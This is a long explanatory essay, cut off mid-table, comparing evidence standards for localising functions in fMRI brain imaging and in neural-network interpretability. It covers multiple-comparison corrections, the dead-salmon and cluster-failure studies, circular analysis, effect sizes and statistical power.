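# When is a localisation claim justified? Evidence thresholds in brain imaging and in neural network interpretability

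## What a localisation claim says and how activity is measured

Functional localisation means assigning a function to a particular part of the brain. Neurologists began by matching patients' injuries to the abilities they had lost. Since the early 1990s, neuroscientists have also used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to study healthy people, tracking blood oxygen in the brain while a person performs a task. *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2008) reports a database search that found more than 19,000 fMRI papers. About 43% of them tried to link a task or stimulus to a brain region.

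A *localisation claim* is a claim that a particular part of a brain or network performs, or contributes to, a particular function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an artificial neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations, now make such claims about parts of language models, as neuroscientists do about parts of the brain. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas and colleagues (2024) pointed out that critics of interpretability were raising issues that cognitive neuroscientists had already dealt with at length.

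Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) made one of the best-known claims about the brain in *The Fusiform Face Area*. They showed 15 people pictures of faces and of assorted common objects. In 12 of the 15, an area of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active when they saw faces than when they saw objects. The paper described this area as a module specialised for face perception. A claim of the same form about a language model would be that one of its layers computes refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example because people can mean very different things by such a claim.

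### Five claims of rising strength

| Claim | The face area | The refusal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Response: the part responds to X | Activity rises when a face appears | Activations change when a harmful request arrives |
| Selectivity: it responds more to X than to alternatives | Activity rises more for faces than for objects or hands | Activations change more for harmful requests than for harmless ones on the same topics |
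| Information: it carries information about X | An observer can tell from the activity whether the person saw a face | A classifier can predict from the activations whether the model will refuse |
| Causal effect: changing it changes behaviour on X | Damage or stimulation alters how well the person perceives faces | Overwriting the activations makes the model refuse more or less often |
| Computational step: it performs a specified step in computing X | The area measures, say, the spacing of eyes and mouth and passes the result on | The layer combines, say, "dangerous topic" with "asks for instructions", and later layers turn the result into a refusal |

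A response to faces is weak evidence that a region is selective for them, since a region that responds to every picture also responds to faces. Showing selectivity requires a comparison, and the result holds only against the alternatives tested. A region that responds to anything alive, or to anything people look at closely, would also respond more to faces than to common objects. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun therefore used that comparison only to find the area, then ran new tests of face specificity inside it.

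Selectivity describes average responses, so a single response from a selective region may carry little information about what was shown. Suppose a region's signal rises by 0.8% on average for faces and 0.7% for objects, but varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Even if the difference is real, someone guessing "face" or "object" from a single reading would be right only about 54% of the time, assuming the readings follow a bell curve. Conversely, Logothetis notes that analysing the whole pattern across many locations can detect differences between two conditions that a location-by-location comparison misses.

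Activity may carry information that the system does not use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of someone throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use that information. In a language model, the same mistake can arise in a more ordinary way. An early layer might detect some other property of the prompt, which then affects both the refusal and the activations the researcher is reading. Those activations would predict refusal very well without contributing to it.

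According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention at one location in a model shows only that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). An edit that garbles everything the model writes will also lower its refusal count. To support a claim about a computational step, a researcher has to name the operation and show that the evidence favours it over other operations that would have produced the same change in behaviour.

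Other authors divide the scale differently. Joshi and colleagues use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual claim is about what the model would have done on the same prompt if something had been changed. Claims about response, selectivity and information are all at the lowest level, association. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use six levels for claims about a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents. Their top level, mechanistic faithfulness, requires an explanation to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to, which is a good test for a claimed computational step. They also warn that meeting one level does not necessarily imply meeting those below it, and this is true of the five claims here too. For example, the optic nerve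 has a causal effect on face perception but is not selective for faces.

Some prominent interpretability papers move from one claim to a stronger one without stating the assumptions this requires. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions under which a causal conclusion would follow. Five treated a validation score, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without stating those assumptions separately. Three did so in part, and two kept validation and causal support separate. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect to find one. The ten-paper audit is better evidence,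 but its sample was small and hand-picked and had a single coder, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

### What a brain scan records

An fMRI scanner detects the firing of neurons indirectly, through a magnetic effect of their blood supply. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Active neurons use 10–15% more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local blood vessels overcompensate by increasing blood flow by 30–50%. Haemoglobin without oxygen distorts the magnetic field and weakens the scanner's signal, so the signal rises when fresh blood flushes it out. This BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal typically rises by only 0.6–0.8% of the baseline, peaks 4–6 seconds after the neural activity, and returns to baseline after roughly 12–20 seconds.

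The scanner yields one number every two or three seconds for each *voxel*, a block of tissue usually a few millimetres across. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one voxel contains about a million brain cells. Logothetis considers this pooling the method's main limit, more serious than scanner quality. When excitation and inhibition in an area rise together, the BOLD signal can rise without any increase in the area's output. Experimenters who recorded with electrodes in monkeys during fMRI saw undiminished BOLD responses in cases where the neurons did not fire at all, while the slower electrical fields around the cells still followed the stimulus. So even the weakest claim in the table, "This region responds to faces", means only that blood oxygen there changes when faces appear, which may reflect signals arriving in the region more than signals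 it sends out.

A *subject* is one person in the scanner, and a *run* is one unbroken stretch of scanning, usually several minutes long. In the simplest design, the block design, the subject alternates between conditions every 20–40 seconds. The analyst then fits a regression to each voxel separately:

y = Xβ + ε

Here y is the voxel's signal over time and ε is the noise. Each column of X is the signal expected from a voxel that responded to only one condition. The analyst computes it by blurring the timing of the blocks with the slow rise and fall of the blood response. The weights β estimate how strongly the voxel responded to each condition. The *contrast* is a difference between weights, such as β(faces) − β(objects). If a voxel has a baseline of 1,000 and rises to 1,008 for faces and 1,005 for objects, the contrast is 3, or 0.3% of baseline.

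The analyst repeats this for tens of thousands of voxels, and some will look active by chance, as researchers demonstrated by scanning a dead salmon. Brains also vary from person to person, so the same function may fall on different voxels. One remedy is a *functional localiser*, a standard contrast that the researcher uses to find the region in each subject before testing it on separate data. *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led* (Kanwisher, 2017) attributes the influence of the 1997 paper more to this method and the picture of the mind it led to than to the particular findings.

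### What researchers record in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. Heads and perceptron do not replace the vector. They add to it. For one token, leaving out some rescaling:

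xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (sum of the outputs of the layer's heads) + (output of its perceptron)

where xₗ is the vector on entering layer l. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Millière and Buckner compare it to a computer's memory: a head reads from a small part of the stream and writes its result into another part, where later layers can find it. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

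A *unit* is a single number computed by the network, such as one neuron's output or one coordinate of a layer's output. A researcher with access to the model can record every unit for every token directly, without relying on blood flow and with essentially no measurement noise. This removes most of the difficulties described in the previous few paragraphs, but researchers still have to decide which parts are worth naming.

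The problem is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which a layer of two units represents three features as directions in the plane at 120° to each other: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The first unit has the value 1 when the first feature is present alone and −½ when either of the others is, so it responds to all three. The layer as a whole still distinguishes them. When one feature is present and the layer's two values are projected onto the three directions, that feature scores 1 and the others score −½, so setting negative scores to zero gives an exact readout. The readout fails when all three features are equally present, because the directions cancel and the layer's values are the same as when no feature is present.

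A localisation claim can be true of a direction across a layer's units even if it is false of every individual unit. A claim about what information the activity contains also depends on the decoder. When two rare features share a single dimension, a suitable nonlinear decoder recovers almost all the variation in both, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

### Five terms for weighing a result

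Suppose a laboratory scans ten people, and in nine of them a region responds more to faces than to objects. If the region had no preference, each person's result would be like a coin toss, and the chance of nine or more heads in ten tosses is 11 in 1,024, or about 0.011. This is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The calculation does not give the probability that the region has no preference, though people often read the p-value that way.

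The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference, which is called the *effect size*. Suppose the contrast averages 0.3% of baseline, with a standard deviation across people of 0.6%. The raw effect size is 0.3%, and the standardised effect size, Cohen's d, is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. With 16 subjects, this average and spread give a p-value of about 0.06, which most journals would treat as a failure to find an effect. With 100 subjects, they give a p-value below 0.00001, although the effect size is the same.

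*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true d is 0.5 and the threshold is the usual p < 0.05, a study with 16 subjects will detect the effect a little under half the time. It would need about 34 subjects to reach 80% power.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree. Suppose researchers scan 20 people on Monday and again on Friday, and rank them each time by the strength of their response to faces. The measurement is reliable if the two rankings nearly match. If Monday's ranking hardly predicts Friday's, a single scan provides little information about how one person differs from another, however small the p-value for the group.

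*Ablation* is an intervention in which a researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input, and then runs the model again. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests when intact and 40 after one head is ablated, the effect is a drop of 50 percentage points. Other components may partly compensate for the loss (self-repair), so the figure reflects both the removal of the head and any compensation by the rest of the model.

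### Five principles for getting from observation to mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers get stuck at the same points, and propose five principles for getting past them. They begin with a preliminary principle that every inference depends on the measurement. For example, activation patching involves copying activations from one run of a model into another, and the results can differ depending on how the researcher alters the input and which score they use.

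The first principle is to treat the choice of part, such as a neuron, head or circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a function is organised at whatever level their method returns. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode the details of a task from the population's activity after excluding every individually selective neuron, so a search for selective neurons alone would have missed much of the task information.

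The next two principles each distinguish between claims in the table. The first separates information that a system represents from information that it uses. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object. The second separates causal relevance from causal role. Hu and colleagues point to songbirds, in which briefly silencing a brain area affects song differently from permanently destroying it. They advise stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, then predicting what an intervention should change, when, and what it should leave unchanged.

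The fourth principle is to study the relations among parts as well as the parts themselves. In mice, activity in a motor-planning area on both sides of the brain predicts the coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the planning period ended. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no study of one side alone could have shown. The fifth principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions, and then to reconsider the original choice of part. Researchers have found that an algorithm in language models can remain much the same through training and across model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. A claim about the algorithm would then remain true across those conditions even if a claim about a specific head, such as head 7 in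 layer 9, became false.

Hu and colleagues ran no experiments for the paper. Their cases show that each gap occurs in at least some cases, and the similarity between the two fields is persuasive, but they picked the cases to fit the principles. They also set no numerical thresholds, so a researcher who followed all five principles would still have to decide how large a contrast to require, in how many subjects or prompts, and how often it should replicate.

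## Brain-activation maps: false positives and the size of effects

A brain-activation map is a picture of a brain in which coloured patches mark the voxels where a test statistic passed a threshold. Software produces it in several steps. It corrects the images for head movement and usually blurs them a little, averaging each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise. It then fits the regression described earlier, which gives each subject one contrast per voxel. In a group study it also warps the brains to fit a common template, so that a given voxel refers to roughly the same place in everyone, and computes for each voxel

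t = mean contrast ÷ (standard deviation across subjects ÷ √n)

where n is the number of subjects. The voxel from the earlier example, with a mean contrast of 0.3% and a standard deviation of 0.6%, has t = 0.3 ÷ 0.15 = 2 when n is 16. The researcher then chooses a threshold and colours every voxel above it. At p < 0.001 with 16 subjects, a voxel needs a t of about 3.7, so this one stays blank.

The colouring discards a lot of information. A voxel with t = 3.8 is coloured, while its neighbour with t = 3.6 looks the same as a voxel with t = 0. The edge of a patch is where the statistic crosses the threshold, so it need not match any boundary in the brain, and it would move if the researcher scanned a few more people.

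### Correcting for 100,000 tests

Early fMRI studies usually used a threshold of p < 0.001, which limits the false-positive rate for each voxel separately. A typical experiment has more than 100,000 voxels, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. If none of 100,000 voxels responds to the task, 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 of them are still expected to pass the threshold. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, especially after blurring, so these false positives form clumps that look like brain regions, although their expected number stays the same.

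*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) showed that an ordinary analysis can find apparent brain activation in a dead fish. The researchers put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They fitted a regression in each voxel, compared the photographs with rest, and kept voxels with t > 3.15 (p < 0.001) that belonged to a group of at least three. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the fish's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

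A search of that size should produce about 8 false voxels by chance, so the fish's 16 aren't very surprising, given the clumping. The researchers also didn't correct for the similarity between successive scans, and ignoring it tends to make t-values too large. One fish is enough to show that the procedure can produce a false region, but not how often it does. In the journal article that followed the poster, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, the same team counted how many studies had corrected for multiple comparisons. Of 260 fMRI studies that the journal NeuroImage published in 2008, 74% had. In four other journals the figure was between 60% and 75%, and at one conference poster session it was 9 out of 42. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a similar count, in which 41% of 241 studies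 from 2007–2012 reported no formal correction.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false voxel (the *familywise error rate*) at 5%, each of 100,000 voxels has to reach p < 0.05 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0000005. In a large sample this means a t of about 4.9 instead of 3.1. The guarantee holds whether or not the voxels are independent. But when voxels rise and fall together, the correction is stricter than it needs to be, because it counts each one as a separate chance of error, and researchers miss real effects as a result.

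A more lenient method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. If 2,000 of the 100,000 voxels have p < 0.001, chance accounts for at most about 100 of them, or 5%, so a researcher who accepts a rate of 5% can keep all 2,000. If only 150 voxels have p < 0.001, chance could account for two-thirds of them, and the researcher needs a stricter threshold. In the salmon, chance would account for about 8 of the 16 voxels. The method does not identify which voxels are false positives, so it supports the map as a whole better than any one small patch.

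Cluster inference relies on the fact that neighbouring voxels tend to behave similarly. As *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, two adjacent voxels are less likely to pass a threshold by chance than a single one is. The researcher first picks a *cluster-defining threshold*, such as p < 0.01 or p < 0.001 without correction, and joins adjacent voxels that pass it into clusters. The software then calculates the cluster size that noise alone would exceed somewhere in the brain 5% of the time, and the researcher keeps only clusters larger than that. This is more sensitive than testing voxels individually, but the p-value applies to the cluster as a whole, so the researcher can conclude that something in the cluster responds without knowing which part. With a lenient cluster-defining threshold, a single cluster may span several anatomical areas, which makes it hard to tell where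 a function is located.

### How often cluster inference goes wrong

The software's estimate of how large a cluster can arise from noise depends on assumptions about the noise. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested those assumptions on real scans of 499 healthy people who were lying in the scanner without a task. They made up task schedules, such as ten seconds on and ten seconds off, drew groups of people at random and ran the standard group analyses in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common software packages. Nobody was following the schedule, so any significant cluster was a false positive. (Randomly initialised networks serve a similar purpose in interpretability.) They ran 3 million analyses, varying the schedule, blurring, group size and cluster-defining threshold. For each combination, they counted how many of 1,000 analyses contained at least one significant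 result. With the error rate set at 5%, about 50 should have.

Tests of single voxels did at least as well as that. Cluster tests did worse, by an amount that depended mainly on the cluster-defining threshold. In an exchange of letters about the paper, introduced by Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (2017), Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, wrote that most tests typically had error rates of 20–40% at p < 0.01 and 5–15% at p < 0.001. Eklund and colleagues had also tried a popular rule of thumb, using p < 0.001 and ignoring clusters smaller than 10 voxels, in a 2015 preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*. The rule produced at least one false cluster in 50–90% of analyses in every program function they tried except one.

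The main cause they identified is that correlations in fMRI noise extend further than in the software's noise model. Noise therefore produces large clusters more often than the model predicts, and tests that use a lenient cluster-defining threshold depend on predicting the sizes of large clusters correctly. The software also treated the smoothness of the noise as constant, although it varies across the brain. In the preprint, the false clusters gathered where the images were smoothest, most often in the posterior cingulate, an area near the middle of the brain towards the back. Two laboratories could therefore both falsely report the same region.

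Eklund and colleagues recommended permutation tests, which derive the noise distribution from the data. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles the group labels thousands of times, records the largest cluster each time and checks whether the real cluster is larger than 95% of those. This kept the error rate at about 5%. To test for activation in a single group, the researcher instead flips the signs of randomly chosen subjects' contrasts. This is valid only if the errors are symmetrical, and Cox and colleagues pointed out that error rates for this test reached 40% in some cases. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols traced much of the excess error to physiological artefacts, such as those from breathing and heartbeat, that were similar from person to person. Cleaning the scans and testing for decreases as well as increases brought the rate down to about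 5% in all three datasets, although for one of them they first had to retrain the cleaning software. Because critics had called their pretend tasks unrealistic, they also tried schedules with longer rests and a different order of events for each person, but these did not lower the error rates of the standard methods.

The 2016 paper became famous for stating in its opening summary that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, withdrew the figure within weeks on the NISOx blog, in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He estimated that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, that 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, that 79% of the corrected studies used clusters and that 24% of those used a threshold of p = 0.01 or laxer. That leaves about 3,500 papers with all four features. Another 13,000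 had made no correction for multiple tests, and Nichols thought these called for "a particularly jaded eye". The journal at first declined to publish an erratum but later agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of" studies and to weakly significant results.

Cox and colleagues called the paper's conclusions unnecessarily alarmist. Fixing the AFNI bug that the press had blamed lowered the error rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example, and the widely quoted maximum of 70% came from a single extreme combination in another package. Eklund and colleagues agreed that quoting the maximum was too pessimistic. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* went further and argued that cluster inference fails only with a low cluster-defining threshold, as the theory predicts. This seems slightly too generous, since typical error rates still reached 15% at the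 stricter threshold of p < 0.001. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, added that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the images.

The most useful letter for readers of older papers came from Kessler and colleagues, who used real task data to check which clusters would survive a permutation-based limit on the false discovery rate. Nearly all clusters defined at p < 0.001 survived, but those defined at p < 0.01 did so reliably only if their corrected p-value was below 0.00001. Eklund and colleagues cautioned that this cut-off might differ with other scanners, software or sample sizes, but its order of magnitude is informative. A cluster defined at a lenient threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.04, is therefore weak evidence of activation there.

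### Measuring an effect where it looked largest

Even a perfect correction for multiple tests does not prevent *circular analysis*, or double dipping, in which a researcher uses an effect to choose voxels and then measures the same effect in the same data. Suppose the true face–object contrast is zero in every voxel, and noise gives each estimate a standard error of 0.1% of baseline. A voxel passes p < 0.001 only if its estimate is above 0.31%, and the voxels that pass average 0.34%. If the true contrast is 0.1% everywhere, the voxels that pass average 0.35%. The reported size is almost the same in both cases because the threshold largely determines it.

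*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) argued that a whole literature had inflated its correlations by reporting only voxels selected for correlating strongly. Papers were reporting correlations above 0.8 between people's brain activity and their scores on personality measures. Such high correlations should be rare, because unreliable measurements weaken the correlation between them. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain measure 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship will on average produce a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles, and more than half said that they had computed a correlation in each voxel and then reported the average of the voxels that passed a threshold. With 16 subjects and no real relationship,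 about 1 voxel in 10,000 will show a correlation of 0.8 or higher by chance, so a search of 100,000 independent voxels would find about ten.

The replies were heated. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) objected that most of these studies had tested every voxel once, which is a valid way to find out where a correlation exists, and then described the results without making a second inference. Using Vul and colleagues' own figures, it estimated the average inflation at about 0.12. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies…”*, Nichols and Poline (2009) considered the argument overstated and the statistical points already familiar, and objected to the demand that authors retract or restate their results.

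Both sides have a point, because they were partly arguing about different claims. A properly corrected whole-brain search can support the claim that activity in some region correlates with a trait. But the size of the correlation in the selected voxels is still biased upwards, as the critics conceded. A researcher who needs to know the size, for example to argue that a region is strongly selective, has to estimate it from other data.

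The error is not confined to correlations or to fMRI. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* gives the example of a group of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after a treatment. The researchers split the neurons by how active they were beforehand and find that the quiet ones became more active and the busy ones less so. This would happen even if the treatment did nothing, since neurons that were quiet by chance in one measurement tend to be less quiet in the next. Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the general problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They found biases that could distort the conclusions in almost half of the imaging studies they examined from well-known journals, according to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*.

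The remedy is to choose the region using one set of data and measure its response in another, as Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun did with the face area. Bennett and colleagues note that a researcher who splits the data in half can even use a fairly lenient threshold to choose the region, because noise that pushed a voxel over the threshold in one half will not inflate its measured response in the other.

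### When every region is significant

All of these corrections guard against calling a region active when it did not respond. With enough data the difficulty reverses, and regions become significant because they did respond, by an amount too small to matter. For a single group, dividing the top and bottom of the formula for t by the standard deviation gives

t = d × √n

where d is Cohen's d, the effect size in standard deviations. A voxel with d = 0.1 has an expected t of 0.5 with 25 subjects and 5 with 2,500. The first value is indistinguishable from noise, while the second passes even the Bonferroni threshold for 100,000 voxels. Nothing about the voxel has changed. Assuming a bell curve, d = 0.1 also means that about 46% of people would show a difference in the opposite direction, which hardly fits the idea of a region that performs the function. Someone studying a language model can reach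 this point even faster. If they run a million matched pairs of prompts, and the difference in a unit's activation within a pair has a d of only 0.01, the expected t is 10.

Scanning the same person more times has a similar effect. In *Whole-brain, time-locked activation with simple tasks revealed using massive averaging and model-free analysis*, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) scanned three people for 100 runs each during a simple visual task, while most studies collect only a few runs per person. They averaged the runs and let the response take a different shape in each region, since many regions did not follow the standard curve. They found signal changes in time with the task in more than 95% of the brain.

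A later experiment with several simple tasks, *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, included a check on whether so much averaging would produce a pattern from any data. Scans of people at rest showed no signal at the rate at which the task blocks repeated. During the tasks, nearly every region showed one, including regions that nobody expected to play a part and the white matter, which consists mostly of connecting fibres. The changes were therefore real, but they need not all reflect work on the task. A person who starts a task also becomes more alert, moves their eyes and may breathe differently, all in time with the blocks.

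The responses were still strongest where neuroscientists would have predicted, such as in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain for visual tasks. The evidence for localisation was in the sizes of the responses, which a map that coloured every significant voxel would have hidden.

*Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* (Noble, Shearer and colleagues, 2026) combined 63 studies from seven large datasets, with 52,979 people in total, and corrected for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. Some studies compared brain activity with traits such as age or test scores, and others compared a task with a baseline. Depending on the type of study, between 79% and over 99% of effects were smaller than d = 0.2, the conventional mark of a small effect. These figures depend on how the researchers dealt with head movement, and many task effects came close to 0.5 without a statistical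 adjustment for it. Even so, most voxels in a typical task map seem to have an effect that is small but not zero, so whether a test can distinguish it from zero depends mostly on how much data the researcher collected.

When Noble and colleagues combined information over larger areas, effects grew modestly for whole networks and substantially for patterns across the whole brain. This pooling helps less with localising an effect than with detecting it, because it blurs the effect's location. Some local effects are nevertheless large. The face area showed a significant effect in 12 of 15 individuals, each tested separately, which would be very unlikely if the effect size were d = 0.1.

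### Mapping the size of an effect

Statistical significance cannot localise a function, since whether a region passes depends on the amount of data as well as on the region. One alternative is to test each voxel against a minimum effect size m instead of zero:

t = (mean contrast − m) ÷ standard error

With 2,500 subjects and a standard deviation of 0.6%, the standard error is 0.012%. A voxel with a mean contrast of 0.06% has t = 5 when tested against zero, but t = −11.7 when tested against a minimum of 0.2%, so it is left off the map. A voxel with a mean contrast of 0.3% has t = 8.3 against the same minimum and stays on the map. More data helps separate the two voxels when the test uses this minimum, whereas a test against zero would mark both.

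The weakness of this method is that researchers have to choose m without an agreed value. Cohen's d is convenient because it has no units, but it depends on noise. Scanning each person for longer reduces the spread between people, which raises d even if the brain's response is the same. Percentage signal change avoids that problem but varies with the scanner and the local blood vessels. A researcher might set m at, say, half the response of a region already known to perform a similar function, and should fix it before seeing the results. If many regions exceed m, claiming that one of them is special requires directly testing the difference between that region and the others.

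*Confidence sets* add a margin of error to the map. Bowring and colleagues (2021) developed them for effect sizes in *Confidence Sets for Cohen's d effect size images*. The researcher chooses an effect size c and draws two outlines instead of one. The inner outline contains voxels whose estimated d is above c by a safe margin, and the outer one contains every voxel whose estimate is not below c by such a margin:

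inner set: estimated d > c + k × standard error
outer set: estimated d > c − k × standard error

The method sets k so that, in 95% of studies, the region where the true d exceeds c contains the inner set and lies within the outer set. Suppose c = 0.5 and k = 3. With 100 subjects the standard error is roughly 0.1, so the inner set contains voxels with estimates above 0.8 and the outer set those above 0.2, which may leave much of the brain in between. With 2,500 subjects the limits are about 0.56 and 0.44. As the sample grows, the two sets converge on the true region, whereas a significance map spreads towards the whole brain. The gap between the sets also shows how uncertain the region's border is, which a single coloured patch does not show.

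The easiest improvement is to publish the whole map without a threshold. Nichols complained on the NISOx blog that after 25 years the field was still showing only rendered images and tables of peaks, while geneticists shared the result for every gene by default. With the full maps, anyone could have applied a stricter threshold to old studies once the problems with cluster inference were discovered. For a single-group test, readers can also calculate the effect size in each voxel as t ÷ √n, where n is the number of subjects. They can then check whether a region left blank in the thresholded map responded almost as strongly as the reported one.

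## Sample size, repeat measurement and analysts' choices in brain imaging

An effect size calculated from a published map is an estimate from one sample. In a small study, it can be far from the true value, and the error tends to be largest for the effects that researchers report.

In a study of 20 people with a threshold of p < 0.001 (two-sided), a voxel passes if its t is above 3.88, which means an observed d above 3.88 ÷ √20, or about 0.87. If the true d is 0.5, the voxel's t will average about 2.3, and it will pass in only about 9% of such studies. Every study in which it passes will overestimate the effect, because the observed d must be above 0.87. The average observed d across those studies is about 1.0, twice the true value.

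With 100 people, an observed d of 0.34 is enough to pass the threshold. The same voxel now passes about 94% of the time, and the average reported d is about 0.52.

A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. If the 20-person study applies a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 voxels, only an observed d above about 1.7 passes. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It resembles double dipping, but it doesn't require a search through many voxels. A researcher who tests a single region chosen in advance will also overstate the effect, on average, if only significant results are published.

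If the next laboratory plans a replication using the reported d of 1.0, it will calculate that 10 people give 80% power at p < 0.05. With a true d of 0.5, 10 people give about 29% power, so the replication will probably fail, and the two laboratories may start looking for a difference between their experiments to explain the failure.

Button and colleagues (2013) estimated the statistical power of 730 neuroscience studies, drawn from nearly 50 meta-analyses published in 2011. They treated the combined effect in each meta-analysis as the true one and calculated each study's power to detect it. The median was 21%, according to *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017), which reanalysed the data. For neuroimaging it was 8%, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*. These estimates may be too high, since the published effects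 that go into a meta-analysis are often exaggerated. But Nord and colleagues also showed that power varied a great deal between subfields and was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect. Low power is hardly a criticism of a study if there is nothing to detect. The 21% median is therefore a poor guide to the power of any particular fMRI experiment.

### Small samples make effects look local

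Low statistical power also changes the shape of a brain map. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated a slice of brain with 4,713 voxels in 10,000 people and correlated the activity in each voxel with a trait such as a personality score. In one simulation, 72% of the voxels had weak correlations with the trait, between 0.05 and 0.14. In the other, 3.8% of the voxels, in a few small patches, had strong correlations, between 0.61 and 0.8. They then drew random samples of 10 to 150 people and kept the voxels with p < 0.01.

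A study of 20 people found 85% of the affected voxels when the effects were strong and local, but a study of 150 people found fewer than 9% when the effects were weak and diffuse. Every sample still found at least one, because among thousands of affected voxels, a few will by chance show correlations large enough to detect. These large correlations appeared in isolated spots, so a sample of 30 people with diffuse effects looked much like one with local effects.

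Cremers and colleagues call this a localisationist bias, and it is a more serious problem for a localisation claim than a missed effect. If a researcher sees two small patches in 30 people and concludes that the function depends on those two places, the apparent localisation may be a result of the small sample. The simulation used correlations with a trait, but the same arithmetic applies to a contrast between two conditions whenever its effects are weak and widespread.

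### Average responses and differences between people

The simulation does not show which kind of brain a real study is dealing with. That depends on whether the researchers want to know if a task activates a region on average or if activity there predicts how people differ. The two questions are easy to confuse because a paper may report results for both from the same scans.

Klapwijk, Jongerling and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size estimation for task-related functional MRI studies using Bayesian updating*, calculated both in four tasks performed by people aged 8 to 28. For each task they took the average contrast in one region chosen in advance, then correlated that contrast with age. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

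| Task and region | People | Average effect (d) | Correlation with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 271 | 1.87 (1.69 to 2.04) | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.47) |
| Winning or losing a gamble, nucleus accumbens | 221 | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.88) | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) |
| Winning money for oneself or no one winning, nucleus accumbens | 156 | 0.57 (0.39 to 0.75) | −0.17 (−0.31 to −0.01) |
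| Judging one's own traits or a control task, medial prefrontal cortex | 149 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.62) | 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.22) |

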